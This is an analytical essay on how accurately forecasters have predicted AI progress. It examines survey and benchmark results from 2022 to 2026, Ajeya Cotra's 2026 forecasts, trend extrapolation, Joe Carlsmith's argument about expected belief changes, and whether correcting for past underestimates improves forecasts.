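The amount of available data explains translation and ChatGPT better. It also helps explain why deep learning worked so well for proteins and so badly for RNA, which has far fewer known structures. But it can't explain why AlphaFold 2's breakthrough came when it did, since DeepMind's competitors had the same known structures. And a shortage of data can't have held back programs that play Angry Birds, because they could have played as many games as their makers had time for.

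The laboratories' choices of what to work on explain the Angry Birds forecasting error better than they explain the others. No leading company put much effort into the game, while DeepMind put a great deal into Go and predicting protein structures. But car companies spent heavily on self-driving for years and still missed their dates. Companies also competed openly over SWE-bench Verified in 2025, and scores rose less than forecasters expected. GPT-4, by contrast, beat most forecasts on MMLU without special training for the exam.

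Where the answer to all three questions is close to yes, forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress. But there are only a handful of these cases, and someone who already knows the outcomes can easily fill in such a table to suit a theory. Hilton's account deserves more weight than the others because he wrote it in 2025, before AI solved hundreds of open problems while still doing poorly at many office tasks. He expected jobs with slow or expensive feedback to lag by two to five years or more, because companies would first have to build ways to collect that feedback.

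## Whether forecasters should now expect faster progress than their methods suggest

Forecasters who know they underestimated AI in mathematics and language could move all their AI forecasts earlier, or only those on certain subjects. They could rely less on judgement and extend trends instead. Or they could change nothing, on the grounds that they have already learned from their mistakes. Some evidence supports each option, and the results from 2025 and 2026 are more mixed than those from 2022.

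### Moving every forecast earlier

The best argument for expecting faster progress is that forecasters kept underestimating it even after earlier misses were published. Steinhardt published the misses on MATH in 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute published those from the XPT in September 2025. Yet in spring 2026, the LEAP panel's experts forecast an end-of-year time horizon that a model nearly reached before the survey closed.

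AI may also be speeding up AI research, which would make past rates of progress a poor guide in many subjects at once. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that a combined test score for the company's internal models had risen by about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with about 15 before. A forecast that extended the earlier rate would have predicted only about half the improvement.

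Some people already make a general correction. *Futures of Intelligence*, a self-published review from February 2026, raises all the probabilities it takes from surveys because it treats underestimation as an established bias.

METR's estimate is weak evidence for such a broad change, though. The increase ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how hard METR assumed the test questions were. Most of the tests also have answers that are easy to check, so we can infer little from the result about robots or office work. And moving every date in the 2016 survey earlier would have made its score worse.

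It is even less clear that misses on short-range questions, such as next year's MATH score, justify changing long-range forecasts, such as those for 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their views on long-run risks.

### The 2025 survey

The best evidence that forecasters have already learned comes from the AI Digest survey for 2025. People answered it around the end of 2024, and it covered five benchmarks, AI companies' revenue and public opinion.

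RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, such as making a program run faster. A score of 0 means no improvement on the code provided, and a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. Cybench consists of problems from professional cybersecurity contests, and OSWorld tests AI systems on simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
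|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

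Four of the five benchmark results were above the median forecast, but two of those were very close to it. Even with unbiased forecasts and unrelated benchmarks, at least four of five results would land above the median about 19% of the time. The survey is therefore little evidence that benchmark forecasts are still biased.

Respondents also judged their own uncertainty well on benchmarks. Some of them gave 80% credible intervals, and by a tally of Epoch AI's figures, 81% of the benchmark intervals contained the result. Only 58% of the revenue intervals did, so the revenue miss was more serious.

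The results may not apply to other forecasters, because these respondents expected unusually fast progress. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Even if people like these forecast benchmark scores about right, people who expect slower progress could still be forecasting too low.

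However, respondents who expected such machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, though the difference could easily be chance. This weakens the idea that expecting general AI early makes someone good at predicting test scores. It doesn't show that a typical AI researcher would have done as well, since the later group also followed AI closely enough to fill in the survey.

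The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath combined two opposite errors. About a third of the people on the survey's leaderboard answered before OpenAI announced o3's score, and their median forecast was about 30% too low. The rest answered after seeing that big jump and expected too much further progress, with a median about 10% too high. They may have been partly misled by the starting figure of 24%, which came from OpenAI's own tests. Epoch AI's tests, which decided the result, often gave lower scores.

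Epoch AI's analyst made a larger version of this mistake. In May 2025 he expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast. He now thinks he read too much into o3.

AI Digest repeated the survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. No interim results seem to have appeared, but traders on Manifold have been betting on one of its questions, how quickly METR's time horizon would double during the year. Around March, they gave a 36% chance to a doubling time under 3.5 months, 17% to one between 3.5 and 4 months, and the rest to slower growth (Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*). In November, Faisal reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, near the middle of the traders' forecast. The survey uses its own formula, so its final figure could differ.

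The LEAP experts' forecast, made a month or two after those odds, implied a doubling time of about seven months. The traders had put only about 8% on anything slower than 6.5 months. Whether forecasters have learned therefore depends largely on which forecasters you ask, and a correction toward faster progress would have improved the LEAP panel's forecast but worsened the traders'.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

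Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey, even though she overestimated progress on every benchmark except FrontierMath. She badly underestimated revenue, predicting about $17 billion. In January 2026, she reviewed those mistakes on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, and made new forecasts for the end of the year.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | Value when she forecast | Her median | Her 20th to 80th percentiles |
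|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% time horizon | 4 hours 49 minutes | 24 hours | 15 to about 40 hours |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | 154 | 169 | Not given |
| Combined annualised revenue | $30.5 billion | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 1% | 2% | 1–7% |

METR's long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 because growth might have sped up. Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. By 5 March, Cotra guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December, if METR could measure it.

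In November, METR put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week. If that means 40 hours, it is at the 80th percentile of her January forecast, which was therefore too low but not a serious miss. Her revised guess now looks too high, unless a newer model more than doubles the record. METR had changed its set of tasks by then, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, revising her forecast after seeing one impressive model may have made it less accurate, at least in hours.

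Cotra also listed ten tasks, giving five of them about an 80% chance of being within AI's ability by the end of the year and five harder ones about a 20% chance. In mid-August she scored them with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol (Planned Obsolescence (2026)).

| Subject | Task given 80% | Her ruling in August | Task given 20% | Her ruling in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Met | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a complicated card game | Not met |
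| Organising | A child's birthday party | Unclear | A wedding with 100 guests | Far from met |
| Video | A coherent four-minute film | Close | A short film that could pass for a festival entry | Not met |
| Designing games | A simple two-hour story game | Probably met | A ten-hour text game as good as one of her favourites | Not met |
| Mathematics | The hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Met | A paper that a top journal or conference would publish | Disputed |

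Cotra first thought the journal prediction had clearly failed, because AI had settled more than a dozen open questions over the summer. Several people then told her that AI couldn't explain its results well enough to write the paper by itself. She judged the prediction ambiguous but "beaten in spirit", since she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics. OpenAI's October release made the mathematical side much clearer, but Dana Moshkovitz complained that she couldn't read one of the papers without AI help, so the objection about writing was still partly valid.

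Cotra felt that AI was reaching her milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted. A simple count gives weaker support for this. Her probabilities add up to five tasks completed by the end of December, so if successes were spread evenly over the year, about three should have come by mid-August. She counted three as met or probably met, or four if the journal paper is included. Her impression seems to come mainly from mathematics, where AI was well ahead of her forecasts, while she thought video and organising were roughly on schedule.

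She didn't automatically raise her estimates for more extreme events, such as her 10% chance that AI would take over nearly all of a leading company's AI research by December. One reason was that she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and AI tends to be better at those. A forecaster who underestimates AI on well-specified tasks might not underestimate its ability to run a company's research.

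### Correcting only some subjects

Cotra's results support moving forecasts earlier for mathematics and perhaps programming, but not in every field. Forecasts for household robots have generally been too optimistic, so moving them earlier would add to the error.

METR's November tests also found a gap between subjects. Time horizons on software tasks kept growing quickly, but models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks. Progress on checkable tasks may yet carry over to open-ended ones, but forecasters who assume this are making a separate prediction.

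It is hard to choose the subjects on which forecasters should expect faster progress without simply listing past errors. In 2025, forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which a computer can check, and underestimated revenue, which depends on whether people find AI useful enough to buy. Dwarkesh Patel's summary would suggest the reverse. He thought AI was becoming more impressive at the rate predicted by people who expect general AI soon, but more useful only at the rate predicted by people who expect it much later. Epoch AI thinks the survey mostly supports him but that revenue may be an exception.

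Running is another exception, since robots managed it earlier than some forecasts predicted, while laundry remained difficult. The categories "language" and "robots" are therefore too broad for a forecaster to use in deciding how far to move a particular date. Narrower categories would fit better, but each contains only a few past forecasts, so any correction for them would be unreliable.

### Extending the trend

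Extending a recent trend can keep forecasters from relying on their sense of what sounds plausible. In the XPT, individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that continued the recent trend. Cybench was the largest benchmark miss in the 2025 survey, and Epoch AI thinks this was partly because respondents discussed how hard the problems were instead of extending the scores.

Extrapolating past trends would also have helped forecasters predict METR's time horizon, but only if they picked the right years. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on METR's early-2026 update, reports that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since.

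So the apparently mechanical rule requires a judgement about which data to use. The same post predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, as companies ran out of room to increase the share of computing they used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Growth had not slowed by November 2026, so someone who ignored this reasonable argument and followed the recent trend would have made a better forecast.

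A trend can also break. Another group of researchers measured time horizons for models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, they predicted that this horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Only months later, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimated that GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the tasks, but even the bottom of its wider range, 8 minutes, is above the 7 minutes predicted for 2028.

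Similarly, many respondents to the 2025 survey said they were extending revenue growth of two to three times a year, but revenue grew about 4.8 times from its corrected starting point. Extending a trend avoids some errors of judgement, but it cannot predict when growth will speed up or slow down.

### Can a forecaster expect to be surprised?

Suppose a forecaster says AI has a 20% chance of passing some test by 2028, but also expects next year's models to be impressive enough to raise that to 35%. This seems inconsistent, because a forecaster who already knows that new evidence will justify 35% should say 35% now.

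The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined this problem in an essay about why people became more worried about AI's dangers whenever a better model came out. He argues that a rational forecaster can predict the direction in which their probability will change but can't expect it to rise or fall on average.

He gives the example of someone who is 99% sure a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result. There is a 99% chance that the probability will rise by one point, to 100%, and a 1% chance that it will fall by 99 points, to zero. The reader should expect a rise, but the average change is

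0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 99 = 0.

In a gradual version, a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill. The chance of death is therefore 8%. A mile downstream, there will be a sign if the river has no waterfall. The passenger has an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the chance of death to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing one, which would lower it to zero. The average is still 8%. The passenger will probably become more worried, and rationally so, but only by two percentage points. A jump to 50% would mean that the original estimate had been wrong or that the passenger had learned something else.

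By the same reasoning, a rational forecaster can't think there is more than a 50% chance that their probability for an event will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will become ten times as large. Someone who puts a milestone at 2% should therefore be at least 90% sure that they will never raise that estimate to 20%. If they are less sure than that, the 2% is probably too low.

Carlsmith found such a mistake in his own work. He had given a 5% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. Together these implied that, if such AI existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. He realised he would be much more worried than that, so the 5% was too low.

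This argument supports correcting a known bias. A forecaster whose method gives 10% for milestones that happen 20% of the time should answer 20%, and should then no longer expect to be wrong in a particular direction. The argument does not justify keeping a biased forecast on the grounds that future errors are unpredictable.

But the argument doesn't show how large the bias is, or whether a forecaster who has revised upwards several times is biased at all. An unbiased forecaster will sometimes get several surprises in a row. Carlsmith also warns that people may react too strongly to something in front of them. For example, a nervous passenger will think a crash more likely once on the plane, but shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand to match. Forecasters may have overreacted in this way in the FrontierMath forecasts they made after o3.

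The rule also applies only to probabilities, not to median dates, which can get later just because time passes without AGI arriving. A median date that usually moves in one direction therefore does not prove that the forecaster is irrational.

### How much four misses prove

Four unrelated results have a 1 in 16 chance of all exceeding an unbiased forecaster's medians. If a single cause, such as a new language model, decides all four, the chance is 1 in 2, because they all fall on the same side of their medians.

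Comparing an unbiased forecaster with one whose median is too low 80% of the time shows how this affects the case for a correction.

| How the four results are related | Chance of four high results if unbiased | Chance if biased | Evidence for bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 6% | 41% | 6.6 to 1 |
| All from one cause | 50% | 80% | 1.6 to 1 |

An observer who began with even odds that the forecaster was biased would end up 87% sure in the first case and 62% sure in the second. The XPT's four misses on AI fall somewhere in between, because better language models contributed to all four results, but each also needed separate progress.

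Counting misses ignores their size, however. The XPT superforecasters gave Olympiad gold, the result they considered least likely, a 2.3% chance. Under their forecasts, the chance of all four results happening therefore couldn't be higher than 2.3%, even if the results shared a cause. For the experts, the limit was 8.6%. A common cause makes the superforecasters' record look less bad than four separate errors would, but the record still doesn't look like ordinary bad luck.

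### A correction that overshoots

A simple way to correct new forecasts is to adjust them by the average difference between past forecasts and results. For test scores, it helps to use odds (the share of questions right divided by the share wrong) because this keeps corrected scores below 100%.

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2024 had learned from Hypermind's three best-known misses:

- MATH in 2022: the forecast was 12.7% and the result 50.3%, so the odds were 7 times too low.
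- MMLU in 2022: the forecast was 57.1% and the result about 68%, so the odds were 1.6 times too low.
- MMLU in 2023: the forecast was 72.5% and the result 86.4%, so the odds were 2.4 times too low.

The geometric mean of these three is about 3, so the forecaster triples the odds in every new forecast. The same rule would turn a 10% chance of a milestone into 25%. The comparison below shows how it would have changed the 2025 survey's four percentage scores, and how a more cautious rule would have changed them by multiplying the odds by 1.7, which is about half as large a correction in log odds.

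| Benchmark | Original forecast | Odds × 1.7 | Odds × 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 93% | 96% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 62% | 74% | 83% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 60% | 72% | 82% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 54% | 67% | 40.7% |
| Average error, in percentage points | 10.1 | 8.3 | 12.7 | – |

The full correction makes the Cybench forecast nearly right, but it makes the FrontierMath forecast so much worse that the forecasts are less accurate overall. The smaller correction improves overall accuracy slightly, but only because of a late change to the best OSWorld score. That score was first recorded as 66.3%, and with that figure the original forecasts would have been more accurate than either corrected set.

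The example exaggerates how badly corrections work, because it uses only famous misses and leaves out Hypermind's good forecast for MATH in 2023. It also applies a correction from one group to another. But people who say that "forecasters underestimate AI" often make both mistakes. A better correction would use all of a group's past forecasts on similar questions, and would be smaller when those forecasts are few or their errors share a cause.

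Corrections can also go out of date. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress in 2025 at between 58% and 84% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario, depending on how the forecasters averaged the results. Someone could reasonably have responded by moving all the scenario's later dates back. But by November, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's study of Anthropic that AI's speedup of its own development was about five months ahead of the scenario. If METR's estimate is right, a correction based on a full year of results was in the wrong direction within nine months.
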